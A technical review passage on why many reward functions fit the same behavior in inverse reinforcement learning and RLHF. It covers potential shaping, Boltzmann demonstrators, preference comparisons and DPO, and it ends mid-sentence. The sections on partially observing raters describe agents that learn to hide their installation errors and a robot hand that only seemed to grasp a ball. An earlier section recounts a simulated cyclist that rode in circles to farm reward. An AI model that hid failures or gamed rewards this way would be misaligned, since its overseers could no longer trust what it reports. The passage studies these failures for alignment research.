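# Partial identifiability of reward functions and its consequences for reward learning

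## Why the same behavior fits many reward functions

Reward learning infers a reward function from what people do or say they prefer. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each step from one state to the next, and an artificial agent tries to make the total as large as it can. Researchers use reward learning when nobody can write the reward function by hand. Chess has an obvious score, but a programmer writing one for driving would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, to use an example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

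Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is reward learning from observed behavior. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. A team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

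Many reward functions usually fit the same behavior, however much of it the observer records. This condition is called partial identifiability. Skalse (2025) illustrates it in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with the everyday fact that people can have several reasons for doing the same thing. Economists who estimate preferences from choices face the same problem, and Rawat and Rust list it among the foundational problems that economics and machine learning share.

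This ambiguity doesn't matter to a learner that only copies behavior, but people usually want a reward function so they can use it where there are no demonstrations to copy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave IRL its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Whether it transfers depends on which of the reward functions that fit the behavior the learner learns.

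### States, policies and returns

An environment consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It does not include the reward. A policy gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action.

An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to show the problem. It has two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", which always succeed. An agent already in the chosen state stays there. An observer watches an agent that always chooses "go to B".

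Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0 for each step in A and 1 for each step in B, which we write as the reward function (0, 1). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards along a course of events. An agent that starts in B and stays there gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it starts in A, it gets nothing on the first step and then the same rewards one step later, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The policy's value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows the policy, so here it is 9 for A and 10 for B.

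Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from an environment and a reward function and looks for an optimal policy, one whose value is as high as possible in every state. At least one such policy always exists. IRL instead looks for the reward function, given the environment and an observed policy. This requires a behavioral model, an assumption about how the person's reward function produces their behavior. Ng and Russell used the simplest model, which assumes that the observed policy is optimal.

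### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and π for the observed policy. Ng and Russell proved that π is optimal under R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Amin and Singh (2016) restate the theorem in this form in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. P_π is a matrix whose row for each state gives the probability of each possible next state if the agent follows π. P_a is the same matrix for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix.

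The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R in the formula is the value function V. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under π, so V = R + γP_πV, and solving for V gives this term. Multiplying V by P_π gives the expected value of the next state if the agent follows π, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value of the next state if the agent takes a once and then returns to π. The inequality must hold in every row, which means that departing from π for one step does not increase the expected return from any state. By the Bellman optimality condition, it follows that no other policy does better than π.

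The zero reward passes this test for any policy in any environment, because if R = 0 then every value is 0 and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every constant reward function also passes, since a reward that is the same in every state cannot favor one action over another.

In the two-state example, V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). The only alternative to the observed action is "go to A", so the condition requires V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0, and the difference works out to R(B) − R(A). All the matrices come down to

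R(B) ≥ R(A).

The reward pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−100, 3) for (R(A), R(B)) all fit the behavior, even though the last makes A terrible and B mildly good. On a graph with R(A) on one axis and R(B) on the other, the pairs that fit fill half the plane. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows that in any finite environment, not just small ones, if some reward function makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, and they are not just rescaled copies of one another.

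Some of this variety is harmless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes the units, as from dollars to cents. Adding the same amount to every state's reward gives the agent an income that it receives whatever it does. Neither change affects which policies are optimal, in this environment or in any other with the same states. For example, (−100, 3) is (0, 1) multiplied by 103 and then lowered by 100, so the two lead to the same choices in all of these environments. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial. They also include the zero reward, although it poses a different problem because no observation of any agent can rule it out.

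A harmful ambiguity appears when we add a third state, C, and an action "go to C", and the agent still goes to B. The condition requires R(B) to be at least as large as both R(A) and R(C), but it does not determine whether R(A) or R(C) is larger. With rewards listed in the order A, B, C, both (0.9, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.9) satisfy it. If B later becomes unavailable, an agent trained on (0.9, 1, 0) goes to A and an agent trained on (0, 1, 0.9) goes to C. The demonstrations can't show which is right, because the demonstrator never had to choose between A and C. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and observing the same agent in other environments can reduce it.

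### Picking one candidate with a linear program

In their abstract, Ng and Russell identify the large set of fitting reward functions as a key issue. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward. But as Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, this requirement still allows reward functions arbitrarily close to zero, such as (0, 0.000001), and leaves the rest of the set as large as before.

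Their remedy was to add a preference among the candidates. For each state, the margin is the value of the next state under the observed action minus the value of the next state under the best alternative action. The learner picks the R that maximizes the sum of these margins minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, subject to the optimality condition and a cap on the size of each reward. The margin term favors reward functions under which the demonstrator's choices were clearly better than the alternatives. The penalty, whose weight λ the user sets, favors small rewards and tends to leave only a few states with any reward. Without the cap, the learner could make the margins arbitrarily large by scaling up R. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

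In the two-state example the margin is R(B) − R(A) in both states. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the program maximizes

2[R(B) − R(A)] − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

Raising R(B) from zero by one unit adds 2 to the objective and subtracts λ, and so does lowering R(A) from zero by one unit. For any λ below 2, the program therefore sets both rewards to their limits and returns (−1, 1). For any λ above 2, it returns (0, 0), the trivial answer it was supposed to avoid. At exactly 2, there is a tie. Such a threshold exists in general. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive a formula for it and suggest searching for a λ just below it, which gives the simplest nontrivial reward function.

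The program does not discover the true reward. The −1 and 1 come from the cap, and a cap of 100 would have produced (−100, 100). With two states this hardly matters, since the two answers differ only in units. The program's choice matters more in the three-state version, where it returns (−1, 1, −1) for λ below 1.5, (0, 1, 0) for λ between 1.5 and 3, and zero for larger λ. All of these answers make A and C equally good. If the demonstrator's reward function was (0.9, 1, 0), the program has replaced a strong preference for A over C with indifference because indifference scores well on margin and size, even though the demonstrator provided no evidence either way.

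Komanduru and Honorio note that earlier researchers chose large margins and sparse rewards to get a unique solution. They propose instead the reward function with the smallest total absolute reward for which every margin is at least 1. In the two-state example, this criterion doesn't pick out a single function, because (0, 1), (−1, 0) and every point on the line between them tie.

The heuristic can still work quite well. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16 by 16 grid, where the agent moved in a random direction 10 percent of the time and the program was given the full optimal policy. The recovered reward function had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean identical up to scale, and a random guess would score around 0), and its optimal policy matched the true one in 94 percent of the squares. This is encouraging, but it is one grid with one reward function, and the score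 depends on how well the true reward fits a heuristic that favors large margins and few rewarded states. Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is likely to return zero when a demonstrator switches between conflicting subgoals, so that no single reward function explains the whole record well.

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, still presents a version of the same margin problem and writes that algorithms of this family "resolve reward degeneracy through margins and priors". "Resolve" overstates what they do, because a prior is a belief, held before seeing any data, about which rewards are plausible, and a margin rule does much the same job without being stated as a belief.

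### Potential shaping

The rewards discussed so far depend only on the state. If rewards can also depend on the transition from one state to the next, another family of reward functions fits the same behavior. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found this family in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They started with a known reward function, rather than inferring one, and asked how an engineer could add bonuses to it that help an agent learn faster without changing which policy is best.

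Naive reward bonuses easily produce unintended behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives the example of a bicycle that receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. If a bonus of 3 is added for every step toward the goal, a step forward nets 2 while a step back still gives −1. With no discounting, as in this example, the bicycle gains reward by going in circles forever. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that this happened with their simulated cyclist, which they rewarded for driving toward the goal but did not punish for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

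The cure is to charge for going back exactly what the agent earned for going forward. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. This is potential shaping. To see why it is safe, follow an agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra terms with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

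Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′. In the discounted sum of these terms, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With finitely many states, Φ is bounded, so for γ < 1 the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero and the infinite sum equals −Φ(s₀). Because this depends only on the starting state, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

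If Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 in the two-state example, the step from A to B gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each stay in B loses 1, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. An agent that starts in A and goes to B gains 9 at once and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so its return from A is unchanged. The return from B falls by 10 whatever the agent does next.

The shaped functions can look nothing like the original. The table shows the result of applying two different potentials to (0, 1), where the agent collects the reward of the state it is leaving.

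| Step | Original reward | With Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 | With Φ(A) = 9, Φ(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B to A | 1 | −9 | −0.9 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who read the original column would conclude that the agent likes being in B. The middle column suggests an agent that likes arriving in B and hates leaving, but gets nothing from being there. In the last column there is nothing to like at all, only a fine of 0.9 for each choice of "go to A". (That potential is the value function itself, and Klassen points out that this choice brings the optimal value of every state to zero.)

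Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when nothing more is known about the environment. The constant shift from earlier is potential shaping with the same potential in every state. If the observer knows the transition probabilities, there are additional reward functions that fit the same behavior, and these depend on those probabilities. The three in the table are equivalent whatever the transition probabilities are, so an optimal agent with any of them makes the same choices in every environment with these states and this discount factor. Changing the environment would therefore not help the observer tell them apart, unlike with A and C.

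## Working out what demonstrations and comparisons can reveal

A learner rarely needs the exact reward function. If every candidate that fits the data leads to the same behavior where the agent will work, any of them will do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a test to apply before collecting any data.

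Start by writing the data source as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns the data that R would produce in unlimited supply. If the demonstrator is optimal, f(R) is an optimal policy under R. If people compare recordings, f(R) is the list of all their choice probabilities. Then write the intended use as a function g. Usually g(R) is the policy that an agent will follow after training on R. Put all reward functions with the same f(R) into one group. More data from this source will never separate the members of a group, so the learner could end up with any of them. The data suffice if

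f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the three-state example, (0.9, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.9) are in the same group. The demonstrations are therefore enough if g(R) is the best policy in that environment, but not if g(R) is the best policy when B is unavailable.

If we can compute one object from another, the first can't contain more information about the reward than the second. So if a table of action values is too ambiguous for some purpose, every policy computed from that table is too, and we don't need to test those policies separately. Skalse and colleagues used this to rank many data sources by how much they reveal about the reward. Their theorems assume a finite environment with known transition probabilities, unlimited data and a correct behavioral model.

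### Demonstrations

Suppose first that the learner somehow knows the Q-function of a policy π, which gives the expected return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Write S′ for the next state, which may be random, and V for the value function of π. Then Q(s, a) is the expected reward of the step plus γ times the expected value of S′, and rearranging gives

E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(S′)].

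The learner can compute everything on the right-hand side, so it can work out the expected reward of each action in each state, but not how the reward depends on the next state. Skalse and colleagues call the remaining freedom S′-redistribution, which means changing the rewards of the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action the same.

For example, suppose that "go to B" fails one time in ten and leaves the agent in A. A reward of 1 for the attempt, whatever the outcome, has the same expected value as a reward of 0 for reaching B and 10 for failing. The second reward function rewards only failure, but it leads to the same choices because the agent can't affect how often the action fails. If the failure rate later changes, the two reward functions can lead to different choices. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, they can't be redistributed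 across outcomes, so this ambiguity disappears.

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and a common behavioral model uses them. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy and β sets how reliably the demonstrator avoids costly mistakes. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = β[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′)],

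so the frequency of a mistake reveals its cost. In the original two-state environment with rewards (0, 1) and γ = 0.9, going to A once costs 0.9. With β = 1, the demonstrator goes to B 71 percent of the time. With rewards (0, 2) the mistake costs 1.8, and the figure rises to 86 percent. An optimal demonstrator would go to B every time in both cases, and the learner could not tell them apart. The learner does have to know β, since doubling the rewards and halving β produces the same behavior.

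Even a Boltzmann-rational policy doesn't reveal potential shaping, because shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions don't change. Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function exactly up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping. The same holds for a maximum causal entropy policy, which maximizes the return plus a bonus for random choices. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, a demonstrator following this policy accounts for their own later randomness when valuing an action.

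An optimal demonstrator reveals which actions are best but not by how much. A reward function R₂ fits if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly the actions that are optimal under the true reward. We can read this as a recipe. Pick any value Ψ(s) for each state, then set the rewards so that the optimal actions just reach it and every other action falls short by any positive amount. Skalse and colleagues call these changes optimality-preserving. They include potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a great deal else.

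The theorem requires that when several actions tie for optimal, the demonstrator takes each of them some of the time. Otherwise, an action the demonstrator never takes might still be optimal, and the zero reward fits the demonstrations again. In the two-state example, this requirement turns Ng and Russell's R(B) ≥ R(A) into R(B) > R(A).

Observers usually record trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, rather than whole policies. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator eventually tries every action, so unlimited recordings cover every reachable state. An optimal demonstrator may never enter some of these states. Its trajectories then constrain the rewards there only by ruling out values that would make a detour into those states worthwhile.

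All this ambiguity is harmless for the most common use of a reward function, which is computing an optimal policy for the environment that the data came from. S′-redistribution and potential shaping are both optimality-preserving, so a learner with any of these three kinds of demonstrator can pick any reward function that fits, provided the recordings reveal the policy wherever the agent will go. In practice, as Skalse and colleagues point out, training often stops short of an optimal policy. The choice of reward function can then matter, because two reward functions with the same optimal policy can rank two mediocre policies differently.

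### Comparisons

Instead of demonstrating a task, a person can watch two recordings and choose the better one. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing a recording with return G₁ over one with return G₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−β[G₁ − G₂])).

A noiseless judge always chooses the option with the higher return, so its rankings lack the information that a noisy judge's errors contain.

A noiseless judge ranks three outcomes the same way whether their rewards are (0, 1, 10) or (0, 9, 10). An agent might have to choose between the middle outcome and a fair coin toss between the worst and the best. The toss is worth 5 in both cases, so the agent should toss if the middle outcome is worth 1 and decline if it is worth 9, but it can't tell from the ranking which choice is right. Noiseless comparisons, unlike most other sources, can therefore fail to determine the best choice even when the environment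 stays the same.

A judge with Boltzmann noise and β = 1 prefers the middle outcome to the worst with probability 0.73 if the middle outcome is worth 1 more, and 0.9999 if it is worth 9 more. With enough repetitions, the learner can calculate the difference in return by dividing the log-odds of the choice by β.

This depends on having unlimited data and on the noise being exactly Boltzmann. A judge picks the worse option about once in 8,100 comparisons when the gap is 9 and once in 1,100 when it is 7, so telling the two gaps apart takes thousands of repetitions of the same question. If the judge also presses the wrong button once in a hundred times, a learner that assumes pure Boltzmann noise will infer a gap of about 4.6 instead of 9. Asking people directly whether they prefer the middle outcome or the coin toss would be more robust.

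The table gives the results that Skalse and colleagues proved for unlimited answers of each type. A fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory.

| What people compare | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with Boltzmann noise of known β | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Full trajectories from a starting state, with Boltzmann noise of known β | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
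| Gambles on full trajectories, without noise | The same, plus the scale of the rewards |
| Fragments, without noise | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |

The result in the first row is weaker than it looks because its proof uses comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. If people choose the step 90 percent of the time and β = 1, its reward must be log 9, or about 2.2. But researchers usually show people two clips of the same length, and then adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison, though it may well change the best policy in a task that can end. For example, an agent that gets −1 for each step in a maze leaves as soon as it can, and one that gets +1 never leaves. In both cases, a judge who adds up rewards is indifferent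 between any two clips of equal length.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proved that comparisons of summed reward can fail in this way, and they doubt that people compare clips by summed reward. Most of us would prefer a clip of an agent walking toward the exit to one of it walking away, even if both last two steps and have the same summed reward. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much return its actions lose compared with optimal ones. A clip of optimal actions has zero regret and any other clip has more, so the answers reveal which actions are optimal, even if they contain no noise. In a grid-world experiment, this model predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. It assumes that people can recognize optimal behavior, which is doubtful in tasks where they lack expertise.

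### Comparing a language model's answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models show raters a prompt x and two answers, and the raters choose one. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1 and the answers' scores in place of returns. They then train the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting version.

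These comparisons leave any term f(x) that depends only on the prompt completely open, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Adding f(x) to both scores doesn't change their difference. It doesn't change the result of training either. The best policy under the drift penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model, τ is the weight of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues used this freedom to skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). But the freedom does mean that scores for different prompts are not comparable. An 8 for a poem and a 3 for tax advice don't show that the poem is better.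 Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend either fixing a normalization or interpreting only the comparisons and rankings that the scores imply.

A more serious problem arises when the model can't tailor its approach to each prompt. Suppose it can't tell three prompts apart and has to answer all of them either directly or carefully. Raters prefer the direct answer on two prompts and the careful one on the third. The careful style is better overall if the first two preferences are slight and the third is strong, and the direct style is better if the reverse is true. The rankings are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which style is better. The prompts play the same role here as the sides of the coin in the coin toss example.

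Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, analyzed this by treating training as a choice of which already-learned strategies to apply to which prompts. They proved that for any such model and any training method that uses only noiseless rankings, there is a true reward for which the result is worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as the square root of the number of strategies. They proved the same for one noisy version of the Bradley-Terry model, so noise can prevent this loss only if its error rates measure reward differences on a common scale across prompts. They expect RLHF to discourage habits such as backtracking, which make a model more reliable overall but look like wasted effort on many individual questions. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives some evidence of trade-offs between prompts in practice. The fit to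 some of 100 held-out examples got steadily worse throughout a DPO run.

So far we have assumed that all raters share one reward function. When raters disagree, pairwise choices don't reveal how they disagree. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters then split evenly on every pair. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, although now everyone puts A in the middle instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the distribution of preferences among raters requires rankings of at least three answers.

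Modeling the disagreement explicitly adds unknowns. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study models that give each answer an average reward and a spread (standard deviation). If we double all the averages and spreads, every choice probability stays the same. This doesn't change which answer scores best on average, but under a drift penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty. To fix the scale, they also ask whether each answer clears two fixed quality thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer clears them with probabilities of 84 and 50 percent, its average and spread must both be 1. In their experiments, however, other reward models and language models supplied these labels, so the scale came from those models.

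Raters may also find two options incomparable because each is better in a different respect, for example when one is faster and the other is safer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters give this answer in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, and showed that, in their model, sufficiently varied comparisons identify the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the comparisons don't determine how strongly the objectives conflict or which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same comparisons.

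Pooling everyone's choices without modeling disagreement can produce the opposite problem, in which no reward function fits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers. Two thirds of choices favor the first answer over the second, two thirds favor the second over the third, and two thirds favor the third over the first. Each result requires a reward difference of log 2. But differences around a cycle must add up to zero, and these add up to 3 log 2.

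### Raters who see only part of what happened

In one early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites this as a case where mistaken beliefs led raters to reward the wrong behavior. Similar mistakes are likely when a language model uses tools and web pages that its users never see.

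*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a rater who has only partial observations of each trajectory, forms a belief about what happened, and compares trajectories by their expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns how good each trajectory looks to the rater and trains the agent to produce trajectories that look good.

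Lang and colleagues define two failures. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes the rater overestimate its performance more than a truly optimal policy would, and so achieves a higher apparent return. In overjustification, the agent makes the rater underestimate its performance less than a truly optimal policy would, but gives up true return to do so. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if each state always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best.

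In two examples, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages. If the log shows nothing about a package, the rater doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. A rater who mostly assumes it never tried will prefer a missing entry to a visible error, so the agent learns to hide its errors. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. A rater who is too suspicious of missing entries teaches the agent to print a long report that the rater would rather not read.

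Lang and colleagues proved that some ambiguity can remain even when the learner has a correct model of what the rater believes. Adding a term to the return function doesn't change the rater's answers if some reward function could produce that term and it averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely and values what they see at 5. Rewards of 5 for both cases fit the rater's answers, but so do 0 when the agent didn't suppress errors and 10 when it did. An agent trained on the second pair learns to suppress errors.

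S′-redistribution also moves reward between outcomes while preserving an average, but the environment determines which of those outcomes occurs. The ambiguity here can change the optimal policy because the average is over the rater's beliefs and the agent chooses whether to suppress the errors.

This problem doesn't always arise. In the long-report example, the answers determine the return function up to a constant, and Lang and colleagues showed that in such cases small errors in the model of the rater cause only small errors in the learned return. But a model that accurate is hard to get, since nobody forms beliefs about the entire state of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* suggests modeling beliefs about a limited set of features instead. This again leaves an ambiguity that depends on the model.

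Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four versions of the software examples, with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Standard RLHF found the optimal policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity still led the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

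## Narrowing the candidates and acting on those that remain

The demonstrations in the three-state example don't show whether A or C is better, because the demonstrator never has to choose between the two. A learner that can change the environment can make the demonstrator choose between them. Amin and Singh turned this idea into a method that recovers a reward function as fully as optimal behavior allows.

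The first step is to rescale every reward function so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. This removes the differences in scale and additive constant that no environment can reveal, leaving only the experimental ambiguity.

### Pricing states with gambles

The method first pairs up the states. From either state in a pair, the agent can stay or move to the other one, so its choices show which it prefers. One environment can contain all the pairs, so observing the agent there eliminates half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this with the preferred states finds the best of d states in about log₂ d environments, and repeating it with the others finds the worst.

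The learner then estimates the rewards of the remaining states. In each of them, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Staying is worth R(s) per step and the gamble is worth 1 − α on average, so if the agent stays, R(s) is at least 1 − α. The learner then changes α and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values for R(s) each time.

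Suppose the true rewards for states A, B and C are (0.9, 1, 0). The pairings show that B is best and C is worst. In A, the agent turns down gambles with expected rewards of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 but accepts one with an expected reward of 0.9375, so after four environments the learner knows that R(A) is between 0.875 and 0.9375. The learner can do this for all states in parallel. With 1,000 states and a precision of one thousandth, it needs about ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten to estimate the rewards of the rest. In general, the number of environments grows as log(d/ε) for d states and precision ε.

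This works only if the agent is optimal in all these artificial environments and its rewards depend only on the state. It also requires complete control over what each action does, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic.

They therefore tested a weaker learner that could only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner knew that no reward exceeded 10, which helped fix the scale of the rewards. Before each round, it compared ten random mazes and chose the one that would rule out the most reward functions in the worst case. After the last round, it used a version of Ng and Russell's linear program to pick one of the remaining candidates.

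Amin and Singh measured error as the largest mistake about any square's reward. With a single maze, the error was above 5 for every combination of maze and program settings they tried. After 25 rounds, it was 0.27 with chosen mazes and 0.97 with the better of two random selection methods. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the reward of each of the five lesser squares, so a learner with random mazes could still mistake one of them for an empty square.

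*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studied a more natural source of variety. For example, a driver cares about courtesy in every task, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking. If the learner can choose the task rewards, it can adjust the known reward of each state until the driver's choice changes. The number of demonstrations needed then grows only as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. Because the task rewards come in known units, only a constant remains undetermined.

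A learner that can't choose its tasks may never identify the reward function, since the same task could come up every day. If it does, the learner can copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count the learner's mistakes, meaning the tasks on which its policy loses more than ε. Their learner encloses the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid and acts on the reward function at the center. After each mistake, the human demonstrates the right policy, which eliminates half of the ellipsoid. The number of mistakes is at most of the order of d² log(d/ε), however many tasks there are, so the learner can end up behaving well without ever identifying the reward function.

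### Demonstrators who act partly at random

Gambles reveal how much an optimal agent prefers one state to another. A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals some of this without gambles, as the previous section described. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains open for an entropy-regularized agent. This is the maximum causal entropy demonstrator from before, which maximizes its return plus a bonus for randomness. Let λ be the known weight of the bonus and let rewards depend on the state and action. Then for any function v of the state, the reward function

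R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

produces the observed policy π, and v is the agent's value function under it. No other reward functions produce π. An observer can therefore assign any value to each state and still find rewards that explain the behavior.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each v(s).

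An agent's choice depends on the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the policy doesn't show how much comes from each. Changing the discount factor helps to separate them because it changes the weight of the future. In the two-state example, compare the original rewards (0, 1) with a reward function that consists only of a 0.9 penalty for choosing "go to A". With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, an agent with either reward function goes to B 71 percent of the time. If γ falls to 0.5, being in B at the next step counts for less, and an agent with the original rewards goes there only 62 percent of the time. The penalty is immediate, so an agent with only the penalty still goes to B 71 percent of the time.

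Behavior in a second environment can also distinguish the two reward functions. Suppose the two actions swap their effects, so that "go to A" now leads to B. The agent with the original rewards will mostly choose "go to A", because being in B gives it more reward. The agent that is penalized for choosing "go to A" will mostly choose "go to B" and end up in A.

Cao and colleagues proved that two such policies determine the reward function up to a constant if the settings differ enough. The same rewards can be written in terms of either policy's value function, and equating the two expressions gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. The settings differ enough if two value functions can contribute identical terms to these equations only when at least one of them is constant. Both changes in the two-state example meet this condition.

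Settings that barely pass are of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward. If γ fell from 0.9 to only 0.89, rather than to 0.5, the agent with the original rewards would go to B 70.9 percent of the time instead of 71.1. An observer would need to see nearly 200,000 choices to detect the difference reliably.

A deadline can also separate present from future rewards. On the last step, the agent considers only its immediate reward and any terminal reward, while on earlier steps it also considers the rewards of later steps. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, proved that if the terminal reward is known and the reward function doesn't change over time, an observer can determine the reward function up to a constant by watching the agent approach the deadline. This requires the agent's possible routes to differ enough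 in how long they spend in each state.

If rewards can also depend on the next state, new environments help less. Suppose the fine is for arriving in A, whichever action led there. Swapping the actions no longer separates this fine from the original rewards, since both agents now want to reach B. The fine is a case of potential shaping, which no new environment can rule out at a fixed discount factor. Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds for entropy-regularized agents too. Changing the discount factor can rule it out, because shaping terms built for the old one no longer cancel.

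### Taking a reward function to a new environment

Engineers often have demonstrations from only one environment but want to use the reward in another. They can try to replace the missing data with an assumption about what the reward depends on. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) assume that the reward depends only on the current state.

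Their method, AIRL, trains two models in alternation. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from those of an artificial agent, and the agent learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. The classifier scores each step with

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

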